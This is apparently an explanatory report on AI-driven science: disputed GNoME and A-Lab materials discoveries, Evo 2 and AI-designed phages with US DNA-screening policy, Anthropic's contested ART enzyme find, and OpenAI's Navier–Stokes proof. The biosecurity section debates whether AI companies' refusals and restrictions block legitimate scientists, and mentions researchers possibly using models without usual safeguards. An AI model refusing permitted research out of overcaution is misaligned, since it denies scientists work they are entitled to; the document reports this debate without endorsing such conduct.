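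For each target, models trained on published recipes suggested starting powders and a temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them, ground the product and measured how it scattered X-rays. Software then estimated how much of the product was the target. If it was less than half, an algorithm chose another recipe to try.

The algorithm's best-documented success was CaFe₂P₂O₉. The early recipes stopped at two intermediate compounds, because turning them into the target would release only 8 meV per atom. The algorithm found a route through a different intermediate, which would release 77 meV, and the product was 75 per cent target. Overall, 30 per cent of the 353 recipes worked.

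### What the critics checked

Cheetham and Seshadri read the first 250 of 2,047 entries in an archive of GNoME's crystals, then picked ten at random from the full list of 384,870. The most common problem was that GNoME gave similar elements separate positions in the crystal. Terbium and samarium, for example, are so alike that they would almost certainly share the same positions at random in a real crystal. Separating them makes a familiar kind of compound look new.

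Two of their checks covered the full list. They found that 41,667 entries, nearly 11 per cent, contained highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium and so had little prospect of use. They also compared the crystals' symmetry with that of crystals in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main record of crystals that people have made. The four most common symmetry types in GNoME's list all lack a centre of symmetry and make up about 34 per cent of it. Only one such type is among the 24 most common in the ICSD, where it makes up 1 per cent. False order lowers a crystal's symmetry, so this is good evidence that the problem was widespread.

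The evidence about novelty is weaker. All ten random entries had a recognisable relative in the ICSD, but if a quarter of GNoME's list had no relative, a random sample of ten would include none of those entries about 6 per cent of the time. A relative also isn't the same compound, and Cheetham and Seshadri were impressed by one of the ten, a new composition in a known structure. Google DeepMind told 404 Media in April 2024 that it stood by its claims, and pointed to the hundreds of predicted crystals that other scientists had made independently. Those crystals show that GNoME's predictions can be realistic, but not that GNoME led anybody to a new material.

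Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded from A-Lab's experimental data that it had discovered no new materials. They checked all 43 products that the A-Lab team had reported, including partial successes and two compounds that needed human help, and found at least one serious fault in 35 of the 36 full successes. In 18 cases the predicted structure fitted the X-ray data so badly that the match meant little. In 24 there was no evidence that the atoms were ordered as predicted, and a disordered version was already known. Three were correctly identified but were already in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database.

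Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, and said their own fits were not definitive. The only compound without a fault in their table was CaFe₂P₂O₉. Mineralogists described this compound in 2023 as a new mineral, crocobelonite, after the A-Lab team had submitted its paper.

### One compound through the dispute

Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide both have the same structure as table salt, with metal and oxygen atoms alternating on a cubic grid. The Materials Project predicted a compound, Mg₃NiO₄, with nickel at the corners of each cube and magnesium at the centres of its faces. A-Lab's robots failed to make it at 1,000 °C. Researchers then reground the powder by hand, heated it again and reported pure Mg₃NiO₄.

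The two oxides also mix in almost any proportion, with the metal atoms scattered at random. The A-Lab team's supplement cites a 1992 study of these mixtures, including one with three magnesium atoms for each nickel atom. That mixture has the same formula as the predicted compound and differs only in how the metal atoms are arranged.

X-ray measurements can distinguish the ordered crystal from one with its metals in random positions. The ordered crystal should produce extra peaks, including one at an angle of about 21 degrees, but Leeman and colleagues found no such peak in A-Lab's data. The structure file that the A-Lab team used for its fit also had the metals in random positions, unlike the predicted structure.

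The size of the crystal's repeating cube fits the same explanation. Its edge is 4.214 ångströms in magnesium oxide and 4.1718 in nickel oxide, and in a random mixture it changes roughly in proportion to the nickel content. A-Lab's sample measured 4.20311, which implies a nickel share of

(4.214 − 4.20311) ÷ (4.214 − 4.1718) ≈ 0.26,

close to the 0.25 in the recipe. An ordered crystal might be about the same size, so the missing peaks are the stronger evidence.

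Heat explains why the atoms would mix. There are many more random arrangements than ordered ones, and this favours disorder more strongly as the temperature T rises. For a mixture that is one-quarter nickel, the advantage of complete disorder per metal atom is

−kT × [0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75],

where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000 °C this comes to 62 meV, or 31 meV per atom if the oxygen atoms count too. For comparison, Szymanski and colleagues put the energy available for forming the ordered compound at only 11 meV per atom. A calculation at absolute zero leaves out the advantage of disorder altogether, because T is zero. The ordered crystal may still be possible by another route, as Leeman and colleagues acknowledge, but A-Lab hadn't made it.

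Other cases were harder to settle. Tin and antimony have 50 and 51 electrons, so they scatter X-rays almost identically, and the ordered and disordered versions of Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ give nearly the same pattern. Leeman and colleagues could explain A-Lab's data with the disordered version, which chemists had reported in 1986, and some tin oxide. They couldn't rule out the ordered version, but there was no reason to claim it without further measurements.

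### The correction

In 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues on the A-Lab team published *Author Correction*, explaining that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and re-analysed the other 40 by hand. They confirmed 36 (not the same 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined) and called four inconclusive, and reviewers checked the work. In the corrected paper, a partly disordered version of a target counts as a success.

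In its correction, the A-Lab team concedes most of the argument about novelty. Of the 42 compounds that the supplement lists as made by the robots or the researchers, 38 have the same composition as a previously reported compound, or a closely related one. The two sides still disagree about how many of the X-ray fits were good enough. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review, treats A-Lab as evidence that robots can carry out a series of syntheses and use the measurements to guide it. That seems fair, and the result is useful, though much less significant than 41 new materials would have been.

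### Companies followed, and so did people

The largest investments came more than a year after the critiques.

| Company | Announced | Sum | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical AI | July 2025 | $55 million | RTX Ventures |
| Periodic Labs | September 2025 | $300 million | Andreessen Horowitz |
| Orbital Industries | June 2026 | $50 million | Plural |
| CuspAI | July 2026 | $450 million | Kleiner Perkins and NEA |

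Two of these companies have direct links to the 2023 papers. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led DeepMind's materials team and co-wrote both papers, founded Periodic Labs with Liam Fedus, a former OpenAI research leader who helped create ChatGPT. The company is building laboratories where AI systems can run their own experiments, and one of its first goals is a better superconductor. *The New York Times* reported that more than 20 researchers had left Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other organisations to join it. Gerbrand Ceder, who supervised A-Lab, became chief science officer of Radical AI. Rock-Torcivia (2026) says in *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* that the company's laboratory can make and measure more than 25 alloys in a day, and mentions a further funding round of about $60 million.

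In this case, the clearest influence on other organisations' research came through staff who moved. Cubuk and Ceder brought practical knowledge that papers leave out, such as which predictions tend to fail and how often a robot breaks a crucible. They also gave investors a reason to believe that a new company could do the work. But the funding attracted people too. Most of the recruits from language-model teams had not worked on GNoME or A-Lab, and they might have joined a well-funded start-up regardless of what happened in 2023.

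The critiques may have strengthened the case for investing in laboratories. If predictions were reliable, a company could license a list of crystals and skip most of the experiments. Cheetham and Seshadri gave investors reason to doubt such lists, and Leeman and colleagues showed that identifying what a synthesis had produced was a bottleneck. Both critiques make experimental data more valuable, though there is no direct evidence that investors reasoned this way.

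In October 2024 Meta publicly released Open Materials 2024, a set of more than 110 million DFT calculations, along with trained models. Its researchers said a lack of public training data and open models was holding the field back. DeepMind had published GNoME's crystals but not its trained models, so GNoME probably contributed to that complaint. However, Meta had been releasing similar data on catalysts since 2020.

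Microsoft's MatterGen generates crystal structures with requested properties, such as a chosen stiffness. Microsoft posted the first version in December 2023, about a week after GNoME appeared, so MatterGen's developers must have done the work independently. *Nature* didn't publish it until January 2025, which can make it look like a response to GNoME.

DeepMind announced in December 2025 that it would open an automated materials laboratory in the UK in 2026, under an agreement with the British government. It planned to combine robots with its Gemini models and to work on superconductors, among other materials. The announcement came ten weeks after Periodic Labs launched with a similar plan. Competition may have affected the timing, but DeepMind had probably started planning before that launch, since a laboratory takes a long time to plan.

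### Public money

The US Department of Energy paid for most of A-Lab, and it now runs a much larger programme, the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order directed the department to join its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into one platform, and to review which national laboratories could run AI-directed experiments. Critical materials are one of the programme's priorities, alongside fields such as fusion and biotechnology.

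In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million for the programme, covering shared computing, AI models and laboratory automation. In March 2026 it invited research teams to apply for nearly $300 million more. Only part of this money is for materials. The department also signed agreements with 24 organisations, including Periodic Labs and Radical AI. The agreements are plans to cooperate, not grants, but they show how quickly the start-ups became partners of the agency that had funded A-Lab.

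Other governments have also invested. Britain's Sovereign AI Venture Fund took part in CuspAI's 2026 funding round, and Singapore's research agency, A*STAR, is working with the company on semiconductors and carbon capture (Verdict's *CuspAI launches AI Materials Foundry, raises $450m Series B*). Canada had already given the University of Toronto C$200 million for automated laboratories in April 2023, seven months before the *Nature* papers.

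Canada's grant is one of several signs that automated laboratories would have spread without A-Lab. *Toward autonomous design and synthesis of novel inorganic materials* (2021) had already reviewed the methods, and the Department of Energy was funding the work before A-Lab was known outside Berkeley. The 2023 papers probably gave officials a vivid example to cite, but the Genesis Mission covers so many fields that it seems unlikely to have depended on results in one. The papers' effect on particular people and companies is easier to trace.

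### Did standards of evidence change?

The best sign of change is an experiment by Di Gianluca and colleagues, published in November 2026. They tried to make 34 compounds that three databases listed as stable or nearly so, though none came from GNoME's list. Citing Leeman and colleagues, they adopted a strict standard that required the predicted ordered structure to form and the compound to be previously unreported. They compared ordered and disordered models for each sample, searched the older literature and published their failures.

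Only three compounds met the standard: GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si. Eight formed either the predicted structure or another ordered one, but three of those were already known. Ten more formed a disordered version of the predicted structure. Under A-Lab's definition, which accepts disorder and doesn't require a compound to be new, about 16 of the 34 (47 per cent) would count as successes, compared with three (9 per cent) under the stricter standard.

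Di Gianluca and colleagues also found an easy way to choose better targets. Eleven of the 34 had a low predicted chance of disorder, were below the hull in one of the databases and had a structure that could withstand its own vibrations. Eight of those formed an ordered structure, and none of the other 23 did. The researchers worked out these criteria after seeing the results, so the criteria need testing on new compounds. An older study suggests that careful selection can work. Gautier and others made 15 of 16 predicted compounds by staying within one well-understood chemical family and choosing compounds with large energy margins.

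Microsoft's team tested MatterGen by having one of its crystals, TaCr₂O₆, made. Juelsholt (2025) pointed out in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* that the sample was disordered and that chemists had already made this disordered compound in 1971. Leeman and colleagues had described the mistake of presenting known disordered compounds as new ones ten months before the MatterGen paper came out.

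Companies' announcements are even harder to judge. CuspAI says its project with the Finnish chemicals firm Kemira screened 300 trillion possible molecular structures and produced 20 "validated novel candidates" in six months. Outsiders can't compare this with the results from Berkeley or from Di Gianluca's group in Florida without knowing what "validated" and "novel" mean here.

Checking such claims requires a good record of known crystals. The A-Lab team trained its X-ray software on the ICSD, and both groups of critics searched it for earlier versions of the "new" compounds. CuspAI now has exclusive rights to train AI on the ICSD and the Cambridge Structural Database, according to Verdict. Chemists may still be able to look up a crystal by hand, but CuspAI's rivals could find it harder to get data to train software to recognise known compounds.

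## Genome and protein design: new capabilities and the turn to biosecurity

Experiments have shown that some DNA written by AI works, and much of the response from other organisations has been about preventing misuse. The best-known genome-design model is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released openly in February 2025. Biologists have since used it to study human disease and livestock, while biosecurity specialists have been working out how to keep such models useful without helping someone make a dangerous virus or toxin.

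### What the models learn

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called nucleotides and written A, C, G and T. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* explains that Evo 2 learns from DNA by repeatedly predicting the next nucleotide in a sequence, much as a chatbot learns from text. Its predictions improve as it picks up the patterns that evolution has left in genomes. According to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), the training data contained 9 trillion nucleotides from all the main branches of life, and the model can process a million at once.

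A model trained this way can also estimate whether a mutation is harmful. Researchers compare the probability that it gives to a stretch of DNA with and without the mutation:

score = ln P(mutated sequence) − ln P(original sequence).

If the original sequence is 1,000 times as probable as the mutated one, the score is about −6.9. A strongly negative score means the mutated sequence breaks patterns that evolution has tended to preserve, so the mutation is probably harmful. Evo 2 predicted the effects of mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, without task-specific training.

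Other groups have tried Evo 2 on their own problems. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* anniversary review, written by the model's developers, describes a test by Jiang and others on the genetic variants of farm animals. The model scored 0.921, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.844 when the test compared only variants of the same type, so part of the first score came from easy differences between types.

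Evo 2 can also write DNA, one nucleotide at a time. Arc's researchers combined it with other models to control which parts of a DNA strand a cell leaves open for reading, and used the pattern of open parts to spell "ARC" and "EVO2" in Morse code. In mouse stem cells, the measured patterns closely matched the designs. The researchers had less success with a more useful task, designing DNA that is more open in one kind of human cell than in another. Only 4 of 24 designs differed more than twofold in openness between the two kinds.

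Protein models work in a similar way with amino acids. The company Profluent used one to create OpenCRISPR-1, which TecnoAndroid's *Claude scopre un enzima simile a CRISPR* calls the first gene editor generated by AI. Such editors are based on CRISPR, a natural system that bacteria use to cut the DNA of invading viruses at precise places.

### Designing viruses that kill bacteria

In September 2025 researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that they had used AI to design complete, working viruses. These were *bacteriophages*, or phages, which infect only bacteria and might one day treat infections that antibiotics can't cure. The researchers based their designs on ΦX174, a well-studied phage with 11 genes. Of the 285 designs they tested, 16 multiplied and inhibited the growth of the target bacteria without affecting unrelated strains.

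Some of the new phages multiplied faster than the original, and a mixture of them could overcome resistance in the bacteria, according to Jewish World Review's *AI life itself*. They are still far from being a medicine. The review *Combating antimicrobial resistance through multimodal data via artificial intelligence* notes that developers would have to check a phage's genome for toxins, study how bacteria and the immune system respond to it, and manufacture it reliably. It credits the design work to Evo 1, while Arc emphasises Evo 2.

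Scientists disagreed about how much had changed. Craig Venter, a pioneer of genome sequencing, told the Washington Post that he wasn't surprised, because AI is good at speeding up things people can already do. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, was astonished, but credited the researcher who had used the AI like "a beautiful piano" (Digi24's *Tehnologia revoluționară care ar putea crea noi forme de viață*). Both reactions are reasonable. Biologists could already build ΦX174 from scratch, and a success rate of 6 per cent is low. But a group that can test hundreds of designs needs only a few to work.

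By March 2026 more than 200 publications had cited the Evo 2 preprint, and users had downloaded the model more than 88,000 times from one site alone. Those figures show interest in the model, but they don't show that research agendas changed. Evo2HiC is a better example of what open release allows. Fang and others made it by compressing Evo 2 and adapting it to study how DNA folds inside cells. Their version needs about 500 times less time and memory. They could build it because Arc had published the parameters, the code and the training data.

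Arc Institute excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants, from Evo 2's training data. It reports that the model did worse on human viruses as a result, and that its attempts at their proteins were "effectively random". The exclusion also makes Evo 2 less useful to anyone developing a vaccine. In open models, the effect of excluding data has only partly lasted, because a developer loses control of the weights once it releases them.

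### Defensive research elsewhere

Most biologists order DNA from companies that build it to a sequence they send. Many suppliers first compare the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. This makes suppliers one of the few places where someone can stop a harmful design before it is made (ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*).

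AI design makes screening harder. A new sequence may work even if it has little in common with any natural one. *From prompts to genomes* points out that this weakens evidence based on similarity and makes testing for function and safety more important. An American screening standard was due to change its criterion from similarity to function on 13 October 2026. Eleven days before that, Ram (2026) complained in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government still hadn't issued the guidance suppliers needed to apply the standard.

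Microsoft researchers had shown why this work was needed in 2025, when they found a weakness in the software that suppliers use for screening. They told the suppliers and helped distribute a fix, then put the sensitive details under managed access, much as OpenAI and Anthropic would later do with some cryptographic findings. Outsiders can't check the whole study as easily as an ordinary paper, but publishing everything would have put suppliers that hadn't installed the fix at risk. The study is one of the clearer examples of agenda spillover in this field, because progress in protein design gave security researchers a new problem.

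Some biosecurity researchers want to grade biological data by hazard, much as laboratories have safety levels for microbes. Most data would stay open, and only the most dangerous kinds would require approval. Arc had to decide for itself which data to leave out of Evo 2. A shared scale would give other developers a starting point, although experts would still have to agree on how to grade each dataset.

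Other organisations test the models. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and described this as the first external review of its kind (Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*). SecureBio and the research institute RAND also studied transcripts from a 2025 experiment in which novices used chatbots in a laboratory. The chatbots often gave incorrect advice, according to a later edition of *Our Picks*. This is mildly reassuring about the models of 2025, but weak evidence about those of late 2026. The same edition mentions Radical Numerics, a start-up whose model is meant to recognise both natural and AI-engineered pathogens.

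Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, has also set targets, described in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). By 2030 it wants more than 80 per cent of companies that sell synthetic DNA or DNA-making machines to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants legitimate customers to be able to get DNA cheaply and easily, which is a useful check on the other goals.

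### From voluntary screening to an American rule

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy on screening synthetic DNA and RNA. Researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy this material from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that those suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders, keep records for at least eight years, and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked. The rules also cover *benchtop synthesisers*, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

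The policy carries out an executive order whose deadline was August 2025, 15 months earlier. The order therefore came before both the report on AI-designed phages and Microsoft's study, so the dates don't fit the idea that the policy was a response to the phages. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the political momentum to security concerns shared by both parties, industry support and a series of biosecurity incidents.

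AI has more clearly influenced the campaign for a law. In June 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI signed a letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory. They argued that AI could weaken the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of reach. Two DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, signed too (Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design*). The request suited the AI companies, since suppliers would do most of the work, but that doesn't make it wrong. The suppliers also stood to benefit, because a rule for everyone would stop less careful competitors from undercutting them.

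Senator Tom Cotton had already introduced a bill in January. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, its provisions include compulsory screening and a place to test new biosecurity tools. NTI wants Congress to merge it with a House bill, make the law cover every supplier in the American market, and have NIST test screening software against AI-designed sequences. AI may therefore affect how governments test screening more than whether they require it.

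Biosecurity experts gave the November policy qualified support. Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder, but he found some of the wording vague and expected a lot of extra work for universities' biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University said screening was only one of many measures, and vaccines and hospital preparedness needed more resources. These comments first appeared in *Science*, and 王 (2026) retells them in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*.

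The policy also applies only within the US, and about 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk. Hopkins thinks foreign suppliers may adopt American rules to keep their American customers. That seems likely for large exporters, but a supplier with no American customers has little reason to do so.

### Four safeguards compared

| Safeguard | What it protects against | Main cost | Main limit |
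|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving hazardous data out of training | A public model that is good at the most dangerous tasks | Weaker models for vaccine and antiviral research | Every developer has to choose to do it |
| Restricting weights | Uses that the developer can't see or stop | Outsiders can't fully test or adapt the model | Another group may train its own |
| Approving users | Strangers gaining access to sensitive tools or data | Delay and paperwork, especially for newcomers | Approved users can make mistakes or lose control of an account |
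| Screening DNA orders | Harmful designs becoming physical material | Suppliers' time and delayed orders | Nearly all suppliers need to take part |

Screening has the broadest reach because it doesn't depend on which model produced a design, or on whether any model did. It is also fairly cheap on average. Suppose, using invented numbers, that suppliers receive a million harmless orders a year and their software wrongly flags one in 200. If staff spend half an hour reviewing each of those 5,000 orders, at $60 an hour, the reviews cost $150,000, or 15 cents per order received. But the burden falls mostly on the customers whose orders are flagged, who have to wait and explain themselves. They are more likely to be people who study dangerous microbes, including vaccine researchers.

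Restricting weights hinders science more. After DeepMind restricted AlphaFold 3, a decision *Nature*'s editor defended partly on biosecurity grounds, other companies soon built similar models. The same could happen with genome models, because most of the data are public. A restriction can still give suppliers time to improve their screening, and a developer that keeps the weights can correct a mistake. Requiring user approval works better for a small set of hazardous data, as in Microsoft's case, than for a general tool that thousands of biologists need every day.

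### Do restrictions do more harm than good?

Some researchers think the precautions have already gone too far. In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* (June 2026), Cremieux argued that restrictions would mostly block legitimate scientists. Cremieux wants Anthropic to have to show that AI is much more dangerous than the dual-use tools biologists already have, such as gene synthesis and CRISPR, and also points out that India and Turkey control medicines more loosely than the United States does, without misuse becoming a major cause of death in either country.

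The comparison with medicines is weak, because a person who misuses a drug mostly harms themselves, while a pathogen can spread. The point about legitimate scientists is stronger, because delays to antibiotic or vaccine research also lead to deaths, and nobody reports the treatments that a laboratory failed to develop because it couldn't get a tool. Large institutions can handle forms and audits more easily than small ones. Under the American policy, one researcher's violation can count against a whole university, so a college without a big compliance office may decide that some safe projects aren't worth the trouble.

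Biosecurity specialists reply that open release can't be undone. A company can close an account or update a model on its own servers, but it can't recall a file that people have already copied. According to ChinaTalk, a safeguard that works 99.9 per cent of the time may still fail disastrously if one capable person finds a way around it. This is a strong argument for caution with a model that would substantially help someone cause a pandemic, but a much weaker one for a model that predicts cancer mutations or designs phages. Most biological models are closer to the second kind.

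The two sides disagree mainly about how much a given model adds to what a malicious person could already do. Tests can narrow that disagreement, which is a good reason to run them before release. In the meantime, screening orders should be the easiest safeguard for both sides to accept, provided suppliers deal with flagged orders quickly. It lets researchers use whatever model they like and still offers some protection if a developer misjudges the risk.

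### Anthropic's possible successor to CRISPR

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced a biological discovery of its own. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) introduced the company's life-science group, formed that spring, and the group's first result. The group's laboratory doesn't handle pathogens that can infect humans. Amodei said the team suspected it had found a new gene-editing mechanism, and Hindustan Times' *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* described the mechanism as a potential successor to CRISPR.

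Scientists at Anthropic asked the company's AI model, Claude, to look for new *reverse transcriptases*, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, in a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins. The search ran for 21.5 hours without human input. Claude's agents found about 200,000 groups of these enzymes and sent the scientists 19 reports (Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*). One report described an enzyme from large phages. Its gene sits beside a partner gene and a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats, a little like those in CRISPR. Anthropic named the combination ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

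Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the way Claude found the repeats is important in itself. The agent picked out the pattern while reading the raw DNA, without being asked to look for it, whereas ordinary software searches for features specified in advance.

Laboratory tests showed that the repeats produce separate short RNAs. In published data from one phage, these made up as much as 8 per cent of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, so they probably have a function. The team hadn't shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses these RNAs. It was therefore too early to call the enzyme a "successor to CRISPR", since a gene editor would also need to act on DNA at a place that scientists choose, in human cells.

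Anthropic released a preprint and an announcement, and said it would like to work with other scientists (The Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude makes biomedical breakthrough discovers novel enzyme system*). It didn't publish the exact prompts. Feng Zhang of MIT, a CRISPR pioneer, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in comments that Anthropic distributed. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota found the results interesting but preliminary, and shares in gene-editing companies fell (Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). A spokesperson for Profluent said the enzyme was already known and only the repeats and the partner protein were new, which was much the same as what Anthropic had said.

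A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed even that. He had come across the enzymes in 2022 and is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes them. He said his group had also found the repeats and the partner protein more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, but hadn't published them. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, confirmed that he and others had known about the systems for years. Mestre had shared drafts and unpublished findings with Claude while using it for his work (The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026)).

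Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication, that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists couldn't see those conversations. Mestre said he couldn't prove that his work had reached the model. He thought it more likely that Anthropic's scientists had guided the search more than the word "autonomous" suggests. Independent discovery is also plausible, since both groups were searching for the same kind of enzyme. Amodei said that a Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic touts AI-led biology discovery*. The full prompts and agent logs would help show how much the scientists directed the search, but not what was in Claude's training data.

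It's too early to say whether ART will change what other laboratories study. Bonnie Berger of MIT noted that scientists often find interesting patterns in DNA, and that the bottleneck is working out what they do. The clearest reaction so far concerns AI tools. Mestre is winding down his projects with Claude and moving to other models, and Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin expects many scientists to hesitate to give unpublished results to such systems.

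### What the frontier labs offer biologists

By late 2026 the large AI companies were all selling or testing tools for scientists. Anthropic launched Claude Science in mid-2026 for biomedical researchers in universities and industry (*Weekly reads* (2026)). OpenAI has GPT-Rosalind, Microsoft has Quine and Google DeepMind has Co-Scientist. Unlike Arc, the frontier labs keep the weights of their strongest models private and provide access through online services. They can therefore monitor use, refuse some biological requests and change the terms later. Scientists have to send their questions and data to the company and rely on its promises about how it will handle that information.

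Those promises matter more now that the companies do research themselves. Drug companies had a similar problem with AlphaFold 3, whose commercial supplier, Isomorphic Labs, also develops drugs. Anthropic's biologists may also have an advantage over its customers. Finkelstein guessed that they had used frontier models without the usual safeguards and a lot of computing. If he is right, a university group with the same idea might have had its requests refused or run out of money.

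Few scientists can avoid this by training their own frontier model, because only a handful of the richest companies can afford to. Scientists working on DNA sequences can run Evo 2 on their own machines, keep their data private and adapt the model. But the full model needs a lot of computing power, and it can't search the literature or plan a project as Claude did.

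## The Navier–Stokes problem and the rivalry between AI labs

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million. The company had started work a week earlier, after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the seven. The rumour arose from work by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University (NYU), and Levent Alpöge, who works at OpenAI's rival Anthropic but had joined the project in his own time. They had solved a related problem with AI tools from both companies, and Buckmaster wondered whether the drafts they had put into OpenAI's tool had helped OpenAI to overtake them.

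### What the problem asks

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to a fluid. If u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f an outside force, then for a fluid of constant density (set to 1 here)

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0.

The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid as it moves. The right side is the sum of the forces on it from pressure differences, friction and any outside push, such as that of a propeller. The second equation means the fluid can't be compressed.

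Engineers and weather forecasters compute approximate solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations every day. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth, or whether it can develop a *singularity* (also called a blow-up), in which the speed at some point grows without limit in a finite time. A real fluid can't do this, so the equations stop describing the fluid at a singularity.

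Viscosity tends to prevent a singularity by smoothing out differences in speed, but limiting the fluid's energy does not prevent one. Suppose a shrinking swirl of width r spins at a speed proportional to 1/r. Its energy is proportional to its volume times the square of its speed, which is r³ × 1/r² = r, so the energy falls towards zero even as the speed becomes infinite. OpenAI's solution is a more complicated vortex that spirals inwards and stretches out like spaghetti, but its energy also stays finite.

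The official problem has four versions, and a proof of any one of them counts as a solution. Versions A and B state that a smooth flow with no outside force always stays smooth. Versions C and D state that a flow can break down even if it starts smooth and the outside force is smooth. OpenAI proved C and D by showing that a fluid at rest can develop a singularity in finite time when a smooth force acts on it.

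This leaves A and B open. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* explains that most experts leave the force out of the equations because they had assumed it made no difference to whether a blow-up could happen. Some may therefore feel that OpenAI found a loophole. OpenAI solved the problem the Clay Institute set, but nobody knows whether its method can work without the force.

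### The method behind both results

Both AI-assisted teams relied on an approach that two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed over several years. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, most specialists were following the example of Thomas Hou and Guo Luo, who in 2013 used computer simulations to find a likely singularity in a fluid inside a cylinder. Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 dissertation introduced techniques that needed no simulation. By 2023 he and Córdoba had shown that an irregular force can cause a singularity in a version of the Euler equations, the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity.

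They build a flow from an infinite series of layers. Each layer is a smooth flow under a smooth force, and together the layers produce a singularity. The trouble is that an infinite sum of smooth functions need not be smooth. A simple example is

sin(4x)/2 + sin(16x)/4 + sin(64x)/8 + …,

where term n is sin(4ⁿx)/2ⁿ. The terms shrink fast enough for the sum to be finite, but their steepest slopes are 4ⁿ/2ⁿ = 2ⁿ, which grow without limit, and the total is so jagged that it has no slope anywhere. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's total force could be irregular for a similar reason, and the Millennium problem requires a smooth one. What remained was to find layers whose forces add up smoothly while their flows still blow up.

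Buckmaster and Alpöge did this for the Euler equations, and OpenAI did it for Navier–Stokes. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) also credits Fan Zheng and notes that OpenAI's paper cites the earlier work.

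### A year of work and a week of computing

Alpöge proposed the collaboration in September 2025, according to *Un professeur de mathématiques accuse OpenAI de s'être approprié ses travaux*. He and Buckmaster used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, which is mainly a coding tool. They made slow progress until August 2026, when Alpöge sent Buckmaster an AI-written proof that Buckmaster called the most horrendous he had ever read. A check in Lean showed that it was correct, and they began rewriting it so that others could follow it.

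| Date in 2026 | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Obtain the Euler proof, with a smooth force | |
| 22 August | Confirm it in Lean | |
| 28 August | | Begins training a new internal model |
| 1 September | | Hears the rumour and starts on all the open Millennium problems |
| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI | Asks for details and offers computing |
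| 5 September | | Finds the Navier–Stokes proof |
| 6 September | Buckmaster has two calls with OpenAI | Finishes the Lean check and contacts the pair |
| 7 September | Publish three papers just before midnight | |
| 8 September | | Publishes its proof |

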